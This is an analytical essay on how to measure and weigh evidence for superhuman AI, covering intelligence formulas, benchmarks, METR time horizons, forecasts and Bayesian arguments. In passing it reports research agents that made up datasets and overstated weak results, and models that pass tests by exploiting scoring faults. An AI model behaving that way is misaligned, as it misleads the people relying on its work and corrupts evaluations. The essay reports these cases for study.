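Kelly supports the prediction with a comparison to physical machines. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut us, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. The comparison is weaker for software, because combining unrelated functions in one physical machine is expensive and awkward, whereas a program can easily call a chess engine when someone wants to play chess. Kelly adds that a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones at their own jobs. That may be true, but a machine can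 surpass people without outperforming every specialised machine, since people are generalists too.

Being better at everything is a demanding standard. If a machine had a 99 percent chance of being ahead on each of 200 independent abilities, its chance of being ahead on all of them would be 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. Definitions of superintelligence avoid this problem by requiring a lead in "virtually all" domains, but someone then has to judge which exceptions are unimportant, which is another way of weighting tasks.

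### Legg and Hutter's weights

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula that weights every task by its simplicity:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E.

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing actions. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and Υ is the agent's intelligence. The measure in Google DeepMind's report on superintelligence uses the same idea.

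An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, while one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. The formula gives a definite answer to Kelly's question about how to combine the dimensions, but people have little reason to accept it. A task that takes 20 more bits to describe than another counts for about a millionth as much. Treating a patient takes far more bits to describe than tic-tac-toe, so medicine would hardly affect the total.

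No program can calculate K for every environment, so researchers can only approximate the score. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that, for almost any agent a computer could run, there is a language in which it scores close to the maximum. The formula shows that a single scale of intelligence is logically possible, but not that it is the only reasonable scale or where people would fall on it.

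### A common factor

Weights would matter much less if abilities rose and fell together, because any sensible mixture of tests would then produce nearly the same ranking. This is roughly what happens with people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise the pattern with a common factor called *g*. One way to calculate it is to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are *k* tests and every pair has a correlation of *r*, that sum accounts for

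(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

of the variance. Five tests with correlations of 0.5 give 60 percent. The figure for people is typically 40 to 60 percent, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, who did the same calculation for AI models.

Krakauer used five tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, and found that a single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variance among 19 models. This seems to show that AI systems have general intelligence in Spearman's sense, and more of it than people. But the factor may have weakened. On four of the tests, it accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when companies began to train models specially for reasoning. The last figure comes from four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a change.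 An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that the factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance.

The high figures are also misleading. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, newer AI models tend to be better at almost everything. AI models also learn from much of the same text, and their makers know which tests they will face. Ilić and Gignac suggested that the scores measure achievement rather than intelligence.

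A common factor among AI models is also a poor guide to how they compare with people. A lawyer who passes a difficult exam can almost certainly remember a new client's name a week later, but a language model that passes the same exam may remember nothing about the client once the conversation ends. The exam predicts the lawyer's memory because these abilities go together in people. A correlation between exam and coding scores among models doesn't show that memory goes together with exam performance in them too.

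### A score for general intelligence

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, borrowed the list of abilities from human testing instead. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities and give each a tenth of the total:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
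|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (percent)** | **27** | **57** |

The zero for storing new long-term memories is not visible in the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system is generally intelligent if it could earn 9 points for quick processing but retain nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

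Different weights would change the result considerably. If memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 percent equally, GPT-5 would score 44 percent. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them, on the theory that a mind is limited by its weakest ability, would give both models zero. Only a perfect score doesn't depend on the weights, because a system with full marks in every ability gets 100 percent under any of them.

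This scale has a test ceiling at the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that could prove new theorems would score no higher there. The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 was by then a year old.

### Leading in more and more areas

Fox, the physicist who wrote about what people can prove about machines, considers the view that a machine could be generally intelligent but could not surpass us overall. Someone who holds this view might say that for every activity in which machines are far ahead, such as chess, there is another in which people are far ahead, such as perception, so the two are about equal overall. Fox thinks this view will become harder to defend if machines overtake people in more areas.

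The strength of his argument depends on the order in which machines overtake people. Suppose there are 20 areas of intellectual work, and compare two hypotheses. On one, machines can eventually lead in all 20. On the other, people will always lead in two. If machines have taken the lead in 10 areas and the order was random, the chance that neither of the two safe areas would be among them is

(10 × 9) / (20 × 19), or about 24 percent.

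Since the first hypothesis makes this certain, the likelihood ratio in its favour is about 4, rising to 19 after 15 areas. But if machines always overtake people in the easiest remaining area, the two safe areas would come last. Both hypotheses would then predict the same results until machines led in 18 areas, so the likelihood ratio would remain 1.

Machines have done best where a computer can check the answers, as in games, mathematics and programming, so the order in which they have mastered tasks is not random. That weakens Fox's argument. But sceptics chose some of the tasks themselves. If someone says machines will never master Go and a machine then does, that is stronger evidence than a win at a task everyone thought was easy.

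Counting areas also requires deciding where one ends and another begins. Chess, draughts and Go could count as three areas or one. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, says that AGI most commonly means a system more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and that AI is superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. Whether a machine meets that definition depends on how tasks are divided, for example on whether mathematics counts as one task or fifty.

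The areas in which people still lead may be ones that other areas depend on. For example, a machine that outperformed people at every task except choosing worthwhile problems would still need a person to direct it.

### Two research questions that nobody had published

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do a whole research project. It used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question. It had internet access, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credits for running experiments. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

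The agents did all the engineering without human help, and they proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents were bad at judging their own work and at changing course. They sent drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents added caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards, although they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's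 GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

An average would hide this kind of weakness. If an agent always succeeds at the engineering but chooses a good experiment only 10 percent of the time, its average score on the two skills is 55 percent. The agent succeeds at only 10 percent of projects that need both.

The result is good evidence that these agents were below the level of researchers who write good NeurIPS papers, because the agents could not have looked up the answers and the reviewers knew the questions well. The scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 were also too low to be borderline, which matters because conference reviews are inconsistent. A repeat of the NeurIPS process suggested that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers.

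Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers, who had spent months on the question themselves, knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Nobody gave other researchers the same six days, so we don't know how many would have done better. Most adults could not have written either paper in any amount of time, so the agents' failure doesn't put them below typical adults. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

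### Measuring AI by how long people take

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, has a way of comparing weak and strong models on one scale. It uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a human expert needs for each. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

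Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is called the 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

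A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable. Suppose that *b* is 1 and a model's horizon is 12 hours. It would complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person 3 hours, but it would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about 7 minutes or less.

METR's human completion times come from professionals who have about five years' experience on average but are new to the project. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the quality of the whole result, which fits what happened to the two research papers.

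In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies a horizon by about 3.6 and the faster one by about 17. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, were closer to four months, which gives a factor of 8.

Projections depend heavily on which rate is used. A horizon of 16 hours would have to double seven times to reach 2,000 hours, or about a working year. That would take 1.7 years at the faster rate and nearly four years at the slower one.

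Both projections assume that whatever caused the growth will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, instead predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error takes up a sizable part of what companies spend on computing. Companies could expand this kind of training very rapidly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but they can't expand it faster than the whole budget forever. A slowdown for this reason wouldn't imply a limit at the human level.

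### Where the measurements run out

In 2026 the best models became too good for METR's tasks to measure accurately. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and in May it added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, it has reached the test's ceiling, and its results don't show how long a task would have to be for it to fail half the time. METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust.

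Cheating also makes the estimates harder. A model sometimes passes by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task, so METR looks for such runs and rescores them where necessary. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeds without cheating four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 70 percent if cheating counts as success, 40 percent if it counts as failure, and 57 percent if the calculation excludes those runs. Because the test has few tasks of the greatest length, this choice can change the estimated horizon a great deal.

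METR can add longer tasks, but human working time would still be a poor measure of quality beyond human ability. Someone has to complete a task, or at least know roughly how they would, to establish how long it takes people, so a task that no person can do has no human working time. The scoring also records only whether a result is good enough, so a program that would satisfy a competent engineer counts the same as one better than any engineer could write.

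A model with a time horizon of a hundred years would succeed half the time at tasks that would take a professional a century. That amount of work would be superhuman, since nobody works for a century, but a large team might do it to the same standard in a year. A rising horizon is therefore evidence that machines will be able to do longer projects without help, but much weaker evidence that they will have better ideas than the best people.

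### An index with no people in it

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't use working time. Epoch AI combines many tests by giving each model an ability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. It chooses these numbers so that the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

fits the actual results as well as possible. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests, provided that other models link those tests. When models get nearly everything right on one test, Epoch AI can add a harder one.

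GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Small differences mean little because the scores are uncertain. Fable 5's uncertainty range was 159 to 166, and it overlapped almost completely with the range for GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about 162.

The index has risen roughly linearly since 2024, by around 15 points a year, while METR's horizons have grown exponentially. These trends are compatible, because steady growth in points would match exponential growth in hours if each doubling of the horizon corresponded to the same number of points. Kelly complained in 2017 that nobody could show him exponential progress in intelligence. METR's chart now shows it on one measure, but whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the unit.

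Epoch AI does not give people a score on the index, so the index has no human level. A model with 162 points is better than one with 150 on the tests that Epoch AI includes, but we can't tell from either score how the model compares with a typical adult or an expert. Giving each model a single score also assumes that the tests largely measure the same thing, which Kelly denies. The index can show that progress hasn't slowed, but not when models passed any group of people, so it can't by itself show whether progress slowed near the human level.

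### What forecasts add

Some forecasters expect machines to surpass people within a few years, while others expect it to take decades. They disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a demanding kind of AGI, a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median forecast for its arrival was 2050, and the median for a separate group of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, was 2047.

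The date leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI won't arrive this century. Someone who held both median views would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5).

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI companies developing a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and a superintelligence within about another year. A superhuman coder does the programming work of the best engineers at an AI company, only much faster and more cheaply. One could appear in 2027 without contradicting the panel, because programming is only one of the occupations in the panel's definition. The disagreement is about how soon AI could do the others. Kokotajlo expects machines that can program to speed up AI research, but the two rejected papers suggest that programming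 may not be enough.

Superforecasters and experts have both underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. That single result favors a forecast of 30 percent over the superforecasters' forecast by a likelihood ratio of 13. The institute's 2026 panel did not have all the same members, but the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is again substantially underestimating progress.

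The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best standard results were then about 75 percent. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and in late 2025 he said it had moved to around 2030. However, in a 2021 essay he predicted the spread of chatbots well before ChatGPT was released.

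These records are too short to show which group is better at predicting superintelligence. Forecasters who correctly predict next year's test scores also won't necessarily be right about 2050, because what happens by then depends in large part on whether present methods keep working.

Forecasts also add less evidence than their number suggests. If ten forecasters all rely on METR's chart, their agreement is not ten separate reasons to expect the trend to continue. Their forecasts add no evidence for someone who has already studied the chart and weighs it as well as they do. A forecaster adds evidence when she knows about a cause that the chart doesn't show, such as a shortage of electricity for new data centres, and explains how much it should change the projection.

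## How much evidence is enough

People who agree about the test results and forecasts can still disagree about whether this evidence is enough. Sceptics about superintelligence often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the phrase famous in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, when discussing claims about levitation, alien visitors and razor blades that stay sharp inside pyramids. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary" and that people now use the phrase to dismiss almost anything outside the mainstream.

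The idea is much older than Sagan. Hume quotes a Roman proverb about a story too incredible to believe even if Cato told it. His own advice was to compare two improbabilities, that the event happened and that the witness is lying or mistaken, and to reject the greater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to get a version of this from Bayes' rule. Write M for the event and E for the testimony. If M is very improbable and the witness would almost certainly report it if it happened, the odds of M after hearing the testimony are roughly

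P(M) / P(E | not-M).

Testimony that an event happened makes the event more likely than not only if false testimony was less probable than the event. If the event had one chance in 1,000 of happening and the witness would wrongly report it one time in 10,000, the odds are about 10 to 1 that it happened.

In these terms, an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a high likelihood ratio. The formula doesn't include how strange the claim sounds. In *Carl Sagan was wrong ordinary evidence is enough*, McMahon mentions the popular claim that we keep breathing in molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. This sounds absurd, but it follows from ordinary measurements. That breath held about 10^22 molecules and the atmosphere holds about 10^44, so if they have mixed evenly, a breath of the same size contains about one of Caesar's.

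Ordinary-looking evidence can also have an enormous likelihood ratio. Laplace imagined an urn with one black ball and 999,999 white ones. Suppose a witness who gets colours wrong 1 percent of the time says that someone drew the black ball. The odds are about 10,000 to 1 that she is mistaken. Now suppose a newspaper that misprints 1 percent of lottery results reports that ticket 382,604 won, out of a million tickets. The report is 99 percent likely to be right. The two events are equally improbable, and the two sources make mistakes equally often. The cases differ because a mistake about a white ball always produces the report "black", while a misprint could produce any of 999,999 wrong numbers.

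A high score on a flawed test is more like the report about the urn, because leaked questions, faulty scoring and lucky guesses can also produce high scores. A computer-checked proof is more like the lottery result, because very few mistakes would produce a valid proof.

### What counts as extraordinary

Deming wants to reserve the word "extraordinary" for claims that conflict with a huge number of observations of the exact opposite, such as the claim that a piece of lead will float in the air. He argues that the claim that people could build a heavier-than-air flying machine was never extraordinary, because the falling stones that everyone had seen had no engines or wings. By this standard, the claim that intelligence can exceed the human level is merely novel, because nobody has built a machine of the relevant size and design and watched it fail to outthink people.

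This standard is too lenient, because a perpetual motion machine would not count as extraordinary if its wheels were arranged in a new way. We reject such machines because well-tested laws of physics apply to new arrangements too. A better test is whether any such law rules out machines that are more intelligent than people, and nobody has found one.

Deming also thinks that if people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one observations to establish that it floats. But the likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply, which means far fewer are needed. By Laplace's rule of succession, which *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) applies to such cases, the odds against lead floating are about a million to one after a million falls. Seven independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, multiply the odds in favor by ten million, making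 them about ten to one. In practice, nobody should believe seven people who say they saw lead float, because physics gives much stronger reasons for doubt than a count of falls, and one magician could have fooled all seven.

Hume's own argument has a related problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek objects that if events unlike any in past experience were maximally improbable, we would have to reject every spectacular scientific discovery.

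### Greater intelligence or a human maximum

If "greater intelligence is possible" means that some physically possible mind would be far better than the best people at most intellectual work, and "humans are near the maximum" means that no such mind is possible, then the probabilities of the two claims add up to 1. At least one claim is therefore at least 50 percent likely, so sceptics and advocates can't both be right to call the other side's claim extraordinary.

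A sceptic can argue that greater-than-human intelligence has the lower prior because no known mind clearly exceeds the best people at most intellectual work, and because predictions of something far beyond all precedent usually fail. The claim also requires a large lead over people in many fields at once, which a single obstacle common to those fields, such as chance, might prevent.

An advocate can answer that a maximum just above the human level would be a remarkable coincidence. Cegłowski, the web developer who criticised Bostrom's book, said that the limit might be twice the human level or 60,000 times it. Suppose the limit lies between one and 60,000 times the human level, and each doubling in this range is equally likely to contain it. The chance that the limit is at most twice the human level is then log 2 / log 60,000, or about 6 percent.

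That figure depends on the scale. If the limit were equally likely to fall in every equal step, rather than in every doubling, the chance would be about 1 in 60,000. The figure also leaves out the possibility that evolution pushed brains towards a physical limit, in which case humans would not be near the maximum by coincidence. If there is a 20 percent chance that this happened, the probability that humans are near the maximum rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.06, or about 25 percent. Nobody can measure intelligence in these units, so the numbers are only illustrations. But it is hard to justify a prior as low as one in a thousand for either claim without assuming the answer. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023), on searches for life elsewhere, says that an overwhelming prior needs a large amount of earlier data behind it, and there are no such data on where intelligence stops.

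Narrower claims can deserve much lower priors. If an unknown company says that it finished a superintelligence last week, Sagan's maxim applies in full, because companies often exaggerate and any given week is unlikely to be the right one. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) makes the same point about a claim that energy is not conserved in particle collisions. The claim's prior is so low that it might remain improbable even if the data favoured it.

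Someone can also argue that a prior is too low without thinking the claim is true. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) gives a personal example, the idea that a technological species lived on Earth before us. Its prior was once very small, on the presumption that such a species would have left obvious traces, and is now still low but no longer very close to zero. Similarly, an argument that persuades a sceptic to raise the probability of superintelligence from one in a million to one in ten changes the sceptic's view a great deal, even though the sceptic still thinks it unlikely.

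Some people think superintelligence is absurd and conclude that one of the premises that lead to it must be false. *One Man's Modus Ponens* explains why this can be reasonable. The philosopher G. E. Moore rejected an argument that the external world doesn't exist because he was more certain that he had a hand than he was of any of its premises. The essay also quotes Caplan, who wrote that people overturn a common-sense view by showing that it conflicts with something even more firmly grounded in common sense. Moore could rely on seeing his hand, but nobody has observed where intelligence stops. The essay warns that this kind of reasoning can license fanaticism, since anyone can call an unwelcome conclusion absurd.

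### Who has to argue first

A burden of proof is a rule that determines who in a dispute has to argue for their view and what happens if they fail. According to *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008), people commonly think that in almost any reasoned argument, one party must prove its claim or lose by default.

Courts need a default because they have to reach a verdict. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that law aims at practical decisions, while a critical discussion often aims only to change how confident people are in a claim. If an advocate of superintelligence gives a bad argument, a listener should usually keep her prior confidence in the claim rather than drop it to zero.

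Even in court, the probability of guilt starts above zero, because a juror who started at zero could never convict anyone. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), a report on statistics in investigations of suspected medical murder, distinguishes the presumption of innocence from an assumption of innocence. It suggests starting as if no evidence set the suspect apart from other potential suspects. If exactly one of fifty people committed a crime, each person's odds of being guilty start at 1 to 49.

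The burden of proof does not always lie on whoever says that something exists, though some people hold that it does. Their rule has a practical basis, because one example can prove that a thing exists, while proving that it doesn't may require looking everywhere. But the result depends on how the claim is worded. The rule puts the burden on the advocate if the claim is "a superintelligence could exist", and on the sceptic if it is "there is a limit just above the human level". The rule also fails in ordinary life. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* mentions the claim that a building site is safe to visit. Someone who says the site has no hazards is denying that something exists, but most visitors would want her to check before they walked in.

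The same paper quotes the philosopher William Lycan, who puts the burden on anyone who says that something is impossible when it isn't obviously so. His rule favours advocates of the possibility claim, but it can't show that they are right. Dividing every angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass wasn't obviously impossible for two thousand years, until a mathematician proved that it was. *Burden Of Proof* (1998) describes another rule, which puts the burden on whoever challenges accepted opinion. Under that rule, the burden would fall differently at an AI company and at a philosophy conference, because accepted opinion differs between them.

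Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, argue that people often use the burden of proof merely as a debating tactic. In 1987, the sociologist Marcello Truzzi suggested a fairer rule, under which critics bear a burden of proof if they say a claim is false, but not if they say only that it is unproven. Someone who doesn't know whether intelligence can exceed the human level therefore doesn't have to prove anything, but she also has no grounds for telling other people to plan as if it can't.

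The burden of proof can shift during a dispute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, once a claim has substantial evidence behind it, those who deny it have to say why their initial doubt should outweigh that evidence, or what other evidence counts against the claim. Even then, the evidence may not be enough to make the claim probable.

### Two tests that share a fault

Suppose a company says that its AI system diagnoses skin diseases better than experienced dermatologists given the same photographs and time. You think there is one chance in five that the claim is true, so your prior odds are 1 to 4. The system then outscores a group of dermatologists on a test. You judge that a better system would do this 60 percent of the time and a system that is no better would do it 20 percent of the time, perhaps through luck or leaked questions. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become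 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent.

A second test gives the same result. A truly better system would pass it half the time and any other system one time in ten, which is a ratio of 5. If the tests are independent, the odds become

(1/4) × 3 × 5 = 15/4,

and the probability is about 79 percent.

Now suppose both tests took their photographs from the same website, which the system may have seen during training. A system that is no better than dermatologists but passed the first test is now more likely to have seen the answers, so it is more likely to pass the second test too. If its chance of doing so rises from one in ten to one in three, while a truly better system still passes half the time, the second result is worth only 1.5. The odds are then 4.5 to 4, or about 53 percent. The general rule is to judge each new piece of evidence in the light of the evidence already considered:

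P(E₂ | H and E₁) / P(E₂ | not-H and E₁).

A third test with photographs from the same website might add almost no evidence. If the system turned out to have memorised the answers, even the first result would lose most of its value as evidence, and the probability would fall back towards 20 percent. A test with photographs taken last week at a hospital that had never shared its records would be much better evidence than ten more tests from the same source.

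Several incredible claims from one source can weaken each other. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* describes a man, Henry, who tells several incredible stories about unrelated events. Each story can support only one event, but all of them support the hypothesis that he is a liar. Similarly, if a company announces ten unrelated breakthroughs that nobody can check, each announcement may make the others less believable. This doesn't apply when ten independent laboratories confirm one breakthrough.

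Even when a result is sound, people can move from the claim it supports to a stronger one that it doesn't. Hongmin Li calls this "claim drift" in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) and recommends stating both claims. Here the company could say that its system beats experienced dermatologists at diagnosis from photographs, but that nobody has shown that it can examine patients or choose treatments.

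### The long chain

Alexander Kruel, who had asked LessWrong for premises and probabilities in 2010, later supplied the premises himself. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he argued that the Singularity Institute was probably a bad choice for donors, because its case depended on many things being true at once. He listed five requirements for an intelligence explosion:

1. Fast self-improvement by a machine is logically possible.
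2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. Dangerous self-improvement is the default result of building artificial general intelligence.
5. People will develop artificial general intelligence quickly.

Kruel gave no figures, but invented ones can show how strong his objection is. If each step has a 90 percent chance given the steps before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 33 percent. Further premises, such as the institute being able to make such a machine safe, would lower the chance further.

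He had good reasons for separating some of the steps, since something can be physically possible but impractical. Half a gram of antimatter could match the Hiroshima bomb, for example, but he cites an estimate that producing it would take two billion years.

Multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were unrelated is a mistake, because whatever is economically feasible must also be physically and logically possible. Someone who is 80 percent sure of the third step should therefore be at least 80 percent sure of each of the first two, and 80 percent sure of all three together, rather than 51 percent (0.8^3). If each of the last two steps has an 80 percent chance given the steps before it, the whole chain has a probability of 51 percent rather than 33 percent.

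If five claims are each 80 percent likely, the probability that all of them are true can be anywhere from zero to 80 percent, depending on how they are related. A long list of steps can also make almost anything look unlikely. If a commuter divides her journey to work into twenty steps and gives each a 95 percent chance of success, her estimates imply that she arrives on only 36 percent of days. If she actually arrives on 98 percent of days, her estimates were too low.

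There may also be several routes to the same outcome. If three independent routes each have a 33 percent chance, at least one of them succeeds with a probability of about 70 percent. But routes to machine intelligence probably share some steps. Suppose that each route has five steps with an 80 percent chance, and that the first two are common to all three routes. The probability is then

0.8² × (1 − (1 − 0.8³)³),

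or about 57 percent. Advocates who count routes without looking for shared steps make the same mistake as sceptics who multiply steps without looking for connections.

Kruel's chain is also about a fast and dangerous machine. Intelligence could greatly exceed the human level even if machines improved slowly, people controlled them well and nobody gave the institute any money. Someone could consistently give the whole chain a 5 percent chance and the possibility of greater intelligence a 90 percent chance. For the same reason, a good argument that greater intelligence is possible supports only a small part of the case for danger.

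Sceptics can make conjunctive claims too. Someone who says that machines will never surpass people at medicine, law, engineering, physics or teaching must be right about all five.

### Believing and acting

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid judging how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on the consequences of being wrong. We want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

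Suppose wrongly accepting a hypothesis costs *a* and wrongly rejecting it costs *b*. Accepting it is better on average if its probability is greater than

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If calling a poisonous drug safe is 99 times worse than calling a safe one poisonous, a drug needs more than a 99 percent chance of being safe before it is called safe. If the two mistakes about the buckles are equally bad, 50 percent is enough.

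The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. This works well for someone who only wants to know whether greater intelligence is possible. But scientists also make decisions before they have any probability to report. The philosopher Heather Douglas described experts who examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer could lead to needless regulation, but people could be harmed if those slides are left out. Someone who tests AI systems has to make a similar choice about whether to count a result when the model may have cheated.

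In the dermatology example, a hospital could reasonably pay for a trial of the system whether the probability is 79 percent or 53 percent, since a trial costs little and the hospital may learn a lot from it. It might want 60 percent before using the system for second opinions, so the shared website would change that decision. It should probably want well over 95 percent before letting the system replace its dermatologists. The hospital needs only one probability estimate for all three decisions.

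It can even be sensible to act on a claim one thinks is false. Suppose a loss of *L* will occur if the claim is true, and a precaution costing *C* would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking when the claim's probability is above *C*/*L*. For example, a safety test that costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $500 million is worth paying for if that probability is above 0.2 percent.

One objection is that people can use high stakes to excuse weak evidence. If *L* has no upper limit, *C*/*L* can get arbitrarily close to zero, and a frightening enough story justifies any expense. Kruel mentions an extreme version, Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens enormous harm unless you hand over your money.

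Douglas argues that the harm a mistake would cause can affect how much evidence is enough, but must not count as evidence itself. A danger to everyone alive is a reason to investigate even a small probability, but it doesn't make that probability larger. Likewise, if accepting the claim would lead to expensive regulation, sceptics should not count that expense as evidence against it.

This doesn't fully solve the problem of the mugger, since even an honest tiny probability can justify a huge expense if the loss is large enough. But people are very bad at estimating tiny probabilities. They may be unable to tell one in a million from one in a billion, a difference that changes the justified expense a thousandfold. The precaution also has to work, and it competes with other uses of the money. Kruel imagined a donor who gives AI a 60 percent chance of wiping out humanity and some other danger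 a 10 percent chance. She should still spend her money on the other danger if the money is more than six times as likely to solve that problem as the AI one.
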